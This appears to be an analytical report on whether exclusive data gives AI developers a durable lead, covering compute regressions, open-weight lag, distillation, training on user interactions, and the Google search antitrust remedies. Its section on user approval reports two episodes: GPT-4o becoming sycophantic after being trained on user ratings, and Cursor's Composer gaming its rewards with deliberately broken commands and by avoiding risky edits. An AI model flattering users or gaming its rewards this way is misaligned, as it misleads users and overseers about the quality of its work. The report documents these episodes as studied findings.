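| xAI | Yes | 13 |
| OpenAI | No | 10 |
| Anthropic | No | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Yes | 7 |
| Google | Yes | 6 |
| Meta | Yes | 5 |
| DeepSeek | No | 2 |

Data-rich companies are at both ends of this list. The figures for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are very uncertain, since each coefficient's standard error is almost as large as the coefficient. Microsoft's figure is more precise, but its open-weight models from this period were mainly the small Phi series, which it trained largely on filtered web pages and textbook-style synthetic text. Training on such text prepares a model well for an exam like MMLU-Pro and doesn't require users' emails or search logs.

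Mertens and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in scores each term explains. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent. Among major developers only, it explains 45 per cent. Developer effects account for 14 to 34 per cent, depending on which models are in the sample, and shared progress for 3 to 10 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives a narrower range for developer effects, of 14 to 18 per cent.)

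At the frontier, compute matters far more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to it. Their performance measure rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of their period, and GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. Greater compute contributed 2.9, enough on its own to produce the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and developer effects only 0.3, while the term specific to GPT-4.5 (ε) lowered the total by 1.3.

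The estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is doubtful, though. Mertens and colleagues used an outside guess of about 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. If the figure were 5 × 10^26 and β stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.2. That would still be much larger than the other contributions. The researchers also found the same broad pattern after excluding every model whose compute estimate came from that source.

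The regression can't show that data hardly matters at the frontier, because it doesn't measure data separately. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from model size and training tokens, so a developer that trained on more text appears in the results as one that used more compute. The quality of its data is included in ν, together with better engineering, fine-tuning methods and the use of stronger models as teachers. The effect of a valuable private dataset would therefore be combined with the effects of these other factors. If a company acquired the dataset partway through the period, part of its effect would be in ε instead, because ν stays fixed.

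One result counts against the idea that private data matters most. Among models from major developers, the most efficient tenth used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth, even after the researchers adjusted for developer and release date. A company can draw on the same archives for all its models, so differences this large within companies must come mostly from how they built each model, including which data they selected from those archives.

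The sample also ends before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning environments, and it excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models back, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. Developer effects also played a somewhat larger role in mathematics than in general knowledge. Both findings are weak evidence that exclusive post-training data could matter more now than it did in the period studied.

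### How long a lead lasts

Since early 2025, Google has repeatedly taken the lead and lost it to OpenAI within a month. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the highest ECI score in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025 and held it for 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro led for 14 days, until GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March 2026. Some of these margins were tiny (GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points), so the two companies are better described as level for much of the time.

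ProPakistani (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro in June, 161 to 160, giving Anthropic its first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. OpenAI had retaken the lead by September, and Anthropic regained it by November.

If a data advantage compounded, as the feedback-loop argument implies, leads should have lasted longer than these. But the group at the top has changed much less than the leader. For most of two years, first place has moved among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This record gives some reassurance that a single developer won't dominate, but little that these three won't dominate as a group.

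### The lag of open-weight models

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones shows how long the leading group as a whole stays ahead. In late May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, and by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI's researchers calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. They took the open-weight model with the highest score so far, found the last day on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than it, and counted the time since that day as the lag. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted the open-weight model as having matched the leading model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

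That test is generous. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. When Epoch AI required open-weight models to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the frontier's pace of 14 points a year gives a lag of nearly seven months.

Even these figures may be too low. Epoch AI says that makers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks, and that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference could arise because outside companies sometimes run open-weight models badly, which would lower the models' scores on private tests. The Czech newspaper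 Hospodářské noviny similarly reports, in *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, that the scores of Chinese open-weight models dropped by tens of per cent overnight when Artificial Analysis added many secret tasks to its index in October 2026.

Later estimates cover narrower skills, and most are longer than four months. A British government institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October Epoch AI put the lag in that field at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

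Commentators disagree about whether closed models' lead over open ones is shrinking. Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking", citing Epoch AI's work to put the gap at three to six months. But Epoch AI's own estimates of the gap rose slightly after October 2025, when it reported an average lag of three months and 7 points for a period that began in January 2023. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) offers some support for both views. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points further ahead on the Artificial Analysis index.

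Abbott argues that a decisive data advantage would have kept the gap between open-weight and closed models steady or widened it. The gap narrowed until early 2025, but since then it has been roughly steady and perhaps a little wider, so the trend is no longer clear evidence against such an advantage. It isn't clear evidence for one either, because the leading closed developers also have far more compute. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, but export controls on chips could explain that on their own.

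Popularity gives a different impression from benchmark scores. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Of their makers, Tencent and Xiaomi have large consumer businesses, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai do not. But OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, and Epoch AI notes that most Claude users probably don't access it through OpenRouter.

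The early leaders in downloads of open-weight models have lost their lead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines the download history of 851,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022. Among models created in the year to August 2025, none of the three was in the top ten developers by downloads, while DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6 per cent. Some of the top ten repackage other developers' models, so the three companies' true shares were higher. OpenAI had little reason to compete for free downloads in those years, but Meta was trying to.

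Income has not spread in the same way. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. A lead of a few months may therefore be very valuable, as long as the developer keeps renewing it.

### What distillation passes on

Ideas leak from the leading developers through researchers who change jobs, published results and the knowledge that something is possible. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Purchased training tasks also reach rivals through shared vendors. Of these leaks, distillation matters most for a data advantage because it works even on data the owner never sells or shows to anyone.

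If a model learned tax law from thousands of commissioned examples, for instance, another developer could train on its answers to tax questions and gain some of that skill without hiring accountants to write examples. This takes very little text. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million.

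Distillation copies only part of a model's ability. DeepSeek distilled R1, a reasoning model, into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how the models scored on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
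| Distilled model | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH, the easier mathematics test, but only about 70 per cent on the other two tests. Looking at MATH alone would therefore overstate how far distillation had closed the gap. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and that small ones tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

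The student model also has to be capable already. One pass over 4 billion tokens with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about 3.4 × 10^20 operations, less than a four-thousandth of what Alibaba used to train that model. Distillation takes so little compute because another developer has already done nearly all of the training.

The copier does not get the owner's private documents, user logs, practice environments or graders, so it cannot filter them differently or use them to train a better model later. It learns only from the answers to its questions, so it misses rare knowledge that nobody thinks to ask about. Only the owner can keep training models in those environments. Epoch AI cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, for which copiers would still need environments.

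For these reasons Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, one of the better examples, is an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

### Accusations and restrictions

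In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times Epoch AI's figure for distilling R1. Lambert thinks that many tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

The White House's science and technology director later made a similar accusation, that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5. According to ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, the director gave the public no proof, and Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train a leading model. That is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable 5's outputs. It is a weaker answer to the more plausible claim that Moonshot had a strong model nearly ready and used another model's answers to finish it, since post-training on a few billion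 tokens can fit into 37 days. The timeline also doesn't rule out the use of outputs from earlier Claude models.

In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, investors at Sequoia Capital credit Chinese developers with excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own, and argue that distillation shortens the last and most expensive part of getting from a good model to a near-frontier one. Their account fits the rankings better than the idea that Chinese developers merely copy. If copying were enough, developers with far fewer resources than Moonshot or DeepSeek would also be four to seven months behind.

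Closed developers respond by looking for unusual patterns of use, closing suspicious accounts and limiting what their models reveal about their reasoning. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop government-backed copiers. A developer could protect its lead more thoroughly by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers. It would lose sales and feedback, but rivals without access couldn't distil the model. The lag of open-weight models would then be a poor guide to the developer's lead, because the index covers only models that outsiders can test.

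### Can a copier overtake?

Many analysts believe that developers who copy leading models can stay close behind but never overtake them. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) predicts that dependence on American models will let open-weight developers "track the frontier, not exceed it". By the time a follower has trained a model on a leading model's answers, the leader has moved on to a newer one. Epoch AI adds that even a follower who understood every new idea on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run.

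On this view, exclusive data can still be worth paying for because it can put its owner in the lead for a few months. To stay there, the owner then needs better data, more compute or a new idea. This reasonably describes what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been doing since 2024.

A follower could still overtake the leaders, however. It can distil from several leading models, combine their strengths and then improve the result with its own reinforcement learning. It can also put the money it saves on catching up into original research, and Epoch AI accepts that being close to the leaders makes it easier to overtake them. There are already examples of overtaking in single fields. On knowledge work, Artificial Analysis ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro above Gemini 4 Carbon, although Google has more private data than almost any other company. Models from xAI and Meta also rank above Gemini.

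To overtake the leaders overall, a developer would probably need about as much compute as they have, and the firms that copy most are short of compute. Leading developers can also use their best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in the next few years even if the difference in compute stays the same. The lags measured so far are from a period when this speedup was still small.

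## Data from customers' use of AI models

A rival can train on a leading model's answers but can't copy the private record of how people use that model, where they correct it, and which results they keep. In 2026 critics began to describe this record, rather than archives of web pages, as the most important data.

In July Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that models learn from "exhaust", meaning people's prompts, agents' use of tools and especially users' corrections. According to Fortune (2026), he warned that businesses pay for the model and also hand over the knowledge that makes it useful. Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, argues that developers have already trained on most of the public internet and now depend on "know-how, not data". Both men have a commercial interest in the subject, since Microsoft sells AI products and Chavez runs a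 company that makes privacy software.

### How use becomes training data

The simplest signal is a rating, such as a thumbs-up. A correction is more informative because it gives the developer a bad answer and a description of a better one. A programming tool can record whether a person accepted a suggestion, edited it or deleted it an hour later.

Agents leave much longer records, which can include the request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran, the errors it encountered and the finished work. A developer could turn such a record into a reinforcement learning environment by restoring the original files and checking whether a new model's solution passes the same tests. Prompts can also reveal how a business works. An insurer that instructs an agent to process claims has to explain which documents to check, in what order, and when to involve a person.

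GitHub says it may collect data from users of Copilot, its coding assistant, including the outputs they accept or modify, the code around their cursor, comments, file names, the structure of their projects and how they navigate them.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them typed ten messages of 50 tokens a week, they would produce 13 trillion tokens a year, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. But much of that text would repeat common questions. Usage data is also most valuable where the developer can tell a good result from a bad one, and a conversation often ends without any sign of whether the answer was right.

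### What developers may train on

Developers treat individuals and businesses very differently:

| Service | Does the developer train on usage? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex for individuals | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, OpenAI's API | No, unless the organisation opts in |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Claude for Work, Anthropic's API | No |
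| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No |

(An API is a connection through which other companies' software can use a model.)

The terms for individuals became looser in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic asked existing users to decide by 8 October 2025 whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. It keeps the data of people who agree for five years, compared with 30 days for everyone else, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. Its July 2026 privacy policy kept the choice about training. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on individual users' interactions with Copilot. It does not train on the stored contents of private projects, but it may use code that Copilot processes while someone works in one.

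If a person who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Google and Meta also disclosed that they may use data from their other services to train language models or personalise chatbots. This lets them develop AI with data they had already collected, at least where privacy law allows it.

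The promises to business customers exclude much of the data that Nadella and Chavez worry about. A bank's instructions to an agent are probably more valuable than a student's request for an essay plan, but the bank is likely to have a business account. Many professionals do use individual accounts, and Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code on those accounts. Still, the largest pool of records that developers can use probably contains less expert work than one would expect from the total number of users.

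### Coding tools that retrain on their users

The best published measurements come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trained the model to make fewer unwanted suggestions.

In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and zero when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

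0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of an edit and possible further suggestions.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit came almost entirely from fewer interruptions. With an initial acceptance rate of 30 per cent, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30 per cent. The model learned from user data when not to make a suggestion, but these results don't show that it became better at programming.

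Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version.
2. It converts their responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for unexpected losses of ability.
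5. If the tests go well, it releases the new version and starts again.

In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28 per cent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are useful but small. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the margin of error or the number of training cycles. They also don't compare the gains with what the same compute could have achieved on simulated tasks, so the advantage over a rival with no users is unknown.

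The design suggests that a flow of new data matters more here than a large archive. The method works best with feedback on the version of the model that Cursor is currently training, so even yesterday's records are less useful. The feedback is also noisy, so each update needs a lot of it. A tool with a hundredth of Cursor's users would take a hundred times as long to collect the same amount. A popular product therefore has an advantage, but it could lose that advantage quickly if its users left.

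Cursor isn't one of the leading developers, though, and it built Composer on open-weight models from Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 per cent on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 64.8 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Composer also trains extensively on simulated tasks, so user feedback can't explain the whole result. But the result suggests that a company with many users in one field can nearly match the best models in that field without owning a frontier model. Usage data may therefore help application companies compete with the large developers as much as it helps those developers pull ahead.

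GitHub offers weaker evidence. It says training on Microsoft employees' interactions increased acceptance rates in several programming languages, but it gives no figures.

A business can also use its own knowledge directly. The investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out relevant information from news stories and financial documents. O'Connor reports in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* that versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. Bridgewater then trained a smaller model with its own experts and data, and accuracy rose to about 85 per cent. This supports the view that private know-how can be very valuable for a narrow task. But Bridgewater kept the know-how, and no AI developer had to collect it.

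### When user approval misleads training

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

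OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the problem. The model did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test instead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later.

The ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and it thinks the changes together may have caused the problem. But the episode shows a weakness in the argument that the company with the most users will have the best model. More ratings reduce random error, but they don't correct a preference for flattery that users share. A developer with 500 million users could fit its model to that preference more closely than one with five million.

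Code edits are a tougher test of a model than user approval, because programmers usually remove edits that don't work. Even so, Composer learned to exploit Cursor's rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. The skill needed to turn feedback into a reliable reward may therefore be as scarce as the feedback.

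### Does usage create a lasting advantage?

The investment research company Morningstar believes that OpenAI and Anthropic are building an early data feedback loop, but that this advantage is not yet fully formed. It also cites Anthropic's operating profits in the first two quarters of 2026 and gross margins of around 80 per cent on running frontier models.

Those margins show that customers will pay far more than the cost of computing an answer, but not why. Morningstar itself credits the leading developers with other strengths, including cheaper compute, talented researchers and experience of training models. Better evidence would come from comparing two versions of a frontier model, one trained with usage data and one without, and finding that the difference kept growing as users increased. If usage data gave developers a growing advantage, leads at the frontier should also be getting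 longer, but first place has continued to change hands within weeks or months.

The consultancy paper *Contested Ground* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the feedback loops seen in search and social media "seem to be largely absent" in generative AI, and that businesses were using several providers at once. But it came out before Anthropic and GitHub loosened their terms, so it may understate how much developers now learn from users.

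In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur doubt that selling access to models will be very profitable for long. When several companies offer nearly the same product and customers can switch easily, competition should push prices down towards the cost of running the model. They calculate that at a net margin of 5 per cent, recovering the projected $4 trillion to $8 trillion of AI infrastructure spending within five years would take annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. They expect today's high margins to fall only after progress slows and developers can no longer charge extra for a newer model.

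They think developers will instead make money from products that are hard to leave. An AI assistant accumulates a company's documents, past conversations, custom instructions and working procedures. A company that switched to an equally good rival would have to rebuild all of that. They call the feedback loop from training on customers' data "as-yet-unrealized", because most businesses have refused to allow such training. But they warn that one willing customer in each industry could be enough to start the loop. That may be too pessimistic, because a model trained on one firm's records would learn that firm's methods, which might not suit its competitors.

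This kind of lock-in doesn't require the developer to train on anything. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an economic model in which the AI model's quality never changes. A company that builds an application on the AI model learns the model's strengths and failures, so each later adaptation costs less, and a rival's unfamiliar model looks more expensive by comparison. If the company can apply that experience to another model, the original developer finds it harder to keep the company as a customer.

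Evidence that customers stayed with a worse or more expensive product because switching was too difficult would support Narayanan and Kapur. In a small example from investment banking, a banker who uses Rogo, a start-up's AI product, told Semafor (*The investment banking AI push is a rising tide*, 2026) that Rogo was already part of employees' work and would keep its place even if OpenAI released something better. Rogo runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so this lock-in benefits the start-up rather than the model developers.

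### Could developers replace their customers?

Dinneen and Vagle worry more about developers learning enough to compete with their customers than about customers being unable to leave. Every major developer promises not to train on business customers' data, but Dinneen and Vagle consider these promises too vague. OpenAI agrees not to use "Customer Content" to develop or improve its services, and Anthropic agrees not to train models on it. Both companies define this content as customers' inputs and the model's outputs.

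This may leave out patterns of behaviour, or summaries that the developer derives from many conversations. Anthropic's wording may also allow it to use the content to write tests for its models, since that isn't obviously training. Developers usually reserve the right to change their terms. Future models may also learn continuously from conversations without anyone storing them, so a promise to delete data would offer less protection.

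A dominant developer could also openly make training on customers' data a condition of access. Dinneen and Vagle point out that Anthropic initially refused to provide Claude Fable 5 to businesses that wanted none of their data retained. Anthropic said it needed the data for safety work and did not train on it, and it has since relaxed the rule for eligible customers. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system for monitoring misuse without keeping business customers' prompts or replies (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*). Both moves suggest that business customers still have bargaining power, probably because they can choose between several good models.

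A developer can learn from customers without training a model on their data. Chavez notes that OpenAI published a study that sorted 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations by task and job title and matched them with the organisations' financial results. Research like this could help OpenAI decide which products to build next, but it would not by itself give a model the skills of the people who wrote the messages.

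Anthropic already sells products for lawyers and designers, which compete with software from Harvey and Figma. But a developer could build such products by hiring specialists, as OpenAI did when it employed more than 100 former investment bankers to train its financial products. OpenAI would have needed fewer of them if bankers' prompts had been enough, or if it had felt free to use those prompts. Semafor's *The mistrust of AI labs bubbles over* reports that Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, pointed out that Claude Code had not put Cursor or Replit, another coding company, out of business.

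To confirm Dinneen and Vagle's fear, someone would have to show that a developer's product used a method found only in a customer's private data. Businesses could test for this by putting invented rules or names in their prompts and checking whether later models repeat them. This test would detect memorised details, but probably not a general way of working that the model had learned from thousands of customers. A change in business terms that made training on customers' data compulsory would be easier to detect.

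### What outsiders can check

California law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms that the company uses information from its users and that its datasets contain trillions of tokens. It doesn't disclose what share of the data comes from users, how many people opt out or how much user data improves the models. *Your data never left your computer* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and that every company developing language models does the same.

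A dispute in September 2026 showed how little such statements explain. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used Codex while working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and OpenAI then announced its own solution to a famous problem about them. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen Buckmaster's work, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products had helped improve its models. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) asked what it means for a company to use someone's data to "improve model performance". Two days later, OpenAI said an internal review had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, including through training.

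Nobody outside OpenAI could check either statement. Dinneen and Vagle want independent auditors to examine how developers use customer data. The auditors could verify such claims without making customers' conversations public.

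## What courts and regulators have found and ordered

Courts and regulators can demand companies' internal documents and question executives under oath, so they see evidence that outside researchers rarely get. How much their findings prove depends partly on the standard of proof. In a US civil antitrust case, the government must show that its claims are more likely true than not. Competition authorities' market studies don't have to meet that standard, because they describe risks without deciding whether anyone broke the law.

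### The US case against Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in web search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. The contracts sent half of all US searches, and the data from those searches, to Google.

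In September 2025, Mehta set out the remedies in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He found that the scale of Google's data was central to its success. An internal Google document describes the data feedback loop: "With every query, we give a little knowledge, and get a little back." Of the distinct phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing. The advantage matters most for rare queries, local queries and questions about recent events. Google uses its records to decide which pages to collect, how often to revisit them and how to rank them.

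Much of this evidence comes from Google's own engineers, so it is persuasive that data improves search, but it is weaker on how much of Google's lead came from data. Google objected that nobody had calculated what share of its data resulted from the illegal contracts, and Mehta held that the law required no such calculation. Under US law, liability requires only that the conduct could reasonably have contributed significantly to keeping the monopoly.

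Mehta also considered Allcott and colleagues' estimate that sharing Google's data would barely change Bing's market share. He accepted that Bing might gain little on desktop computers, but pointed out that the study left out phones, where Bing handles 1.3 per cent of searches and Google 94.9 per cent. He expected smaller search engines to gain more.

### What Google must share, and with whom

Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" parts of its index of web pages and some data on how people use its results. Google must also supply them with search results and text advertisements while they build their own systems. The judgment lasts six years. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, share its advertising data or stop paying to be the default search engine.

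Google's economic expert argued that making Google share its data would weaken everyone's incentive to innovate, because Google could not keep the full benefit of its improvements and competitors could copy them. The government's expert replied that stronger competitors would force Google to keep improving. Judge Mehta responded to the objection by narrowing the data to be shared and excluding Google's ranking technology, but he still ordered sharing.

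In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in December, he explained that to qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. It must also requalify every year. He resolved remaining doubts in the government's favour, as US law requires once a violation is proven, so the details of the remedy are not separate findings about the value of data.

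AI companies can qualify if a main function of their products is answering questions on a wide range of subjects. Mehta included these companies because chatbots rely on search engines and increasingly compete with them. A language model has no information about events after its training, so a chatbot often runs a web search and bases its answer on the results, which is called grounding. OpenAI had asked Google for a partnership to ground OpenAI's models, and Google declined. An OpenAI executive estimated that a little over half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on rare queries.

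The same opinions offer little support for the idea that search data has given Google better AI models. Mehta found that Google's models had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy or on other technical benchmarks, and that competition among AI developers was intense. That finding relied on an expert called by Google, but the government's computer science expert declined to say whether Google's models were better. Mehta included AI companies as a precaution, based on a forecast that Google's dominance could spread to a new market.

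### Delays and doubts about the US remedy

The judgment took effect in February 2026, but the data had not reached competitors by the autumn. Google's appeal asks the higher court to overturn the ruling or at least exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, which it says are succeeding without its help, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). Mehta refused in May to pause data sharing during the appeal because the sharing was still months away. He told the government to give 45 days' notice before any sharing starts, so that Google can ask again for a pause.

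By late October, Mehta was worried about the slow preparations (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). The government has asked that court to consider banning payments for default placement (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026).

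Even if the remedy survives the appeal, it may not fix the problem Mehta found, which was that default contracts had deprived competitors of data. Google can still pay for defaults, provided that the contracts are not exclusive and last no more than a year, so new data will keep flowing mainly to Google. Business Standard describes the data competitors will receive as a one-time snapshot, which cannot help them answer questions about events after it was taken.

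Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, is more hopeful about the remedies, provided that the data is fresh, its price reflects costs and competitors can combine the data with other sources. Competitors would still have to invest heavily, because they may use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of queries in the first year and a smaller share later.

It is also unclear how complete an index a competitor needs. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's, and fears that the court has weakened a good idea so much that it no longer works. Tech Policy Press cites a 2020 British estimate that Bing operates with an index about a fifth the size of Google's, and adds that grounding a chatbot may require only a smaller set of good pages. Google grounds its Gemini models with a faster system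 that retrieves fewer documents than its main search engine.

### Europe's rule on search data

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with other search engines on fair terms, after removing anything that would identify the people who searched. The duty has applied since March 2024 and follows from Google's size, so the European Commission did not have to prove that Google had harmed competition. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must comply. That decision is binding but doesn't find a breach or impose a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

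Google already had a programme for sharing search data, but almost nobody used it. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries, the kind that competitors most need. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that the data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived.

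Under the new method, Google must remove account names, exact times and queries with rare terms such as full names or street addresses. It must then check that at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language. This threshold doesn't apply to a query's wording, so an unusual query made of common words can stay in the dataset. Each competitor will get data for up to five years, and the data will be at least a week old.

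AI chatbots that search the web qualify to receive Google's search data. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that recipients may use the data to improve their search functions, including grounding, but not to train general-purpose AI models. The rule addresses Google's advantage in finding current information. If Google's search records also help it train better models, competitors cannot use the shared data to match that advantage.

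| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Court found an illegal monopoly | Duty on very large platforms |
| Shared data | Parts of the index, some user data | Queries, rankings, clicks and views |
| Chatbots that search | Can qualify | Can qualify |
| Age of data | One-time snapshot | Continuing supply, at least a week old |
| Duration | Six-year judgment | Up to five years per recipient |
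| Start | Not under way by late October 2026 | Due from January 2027 |

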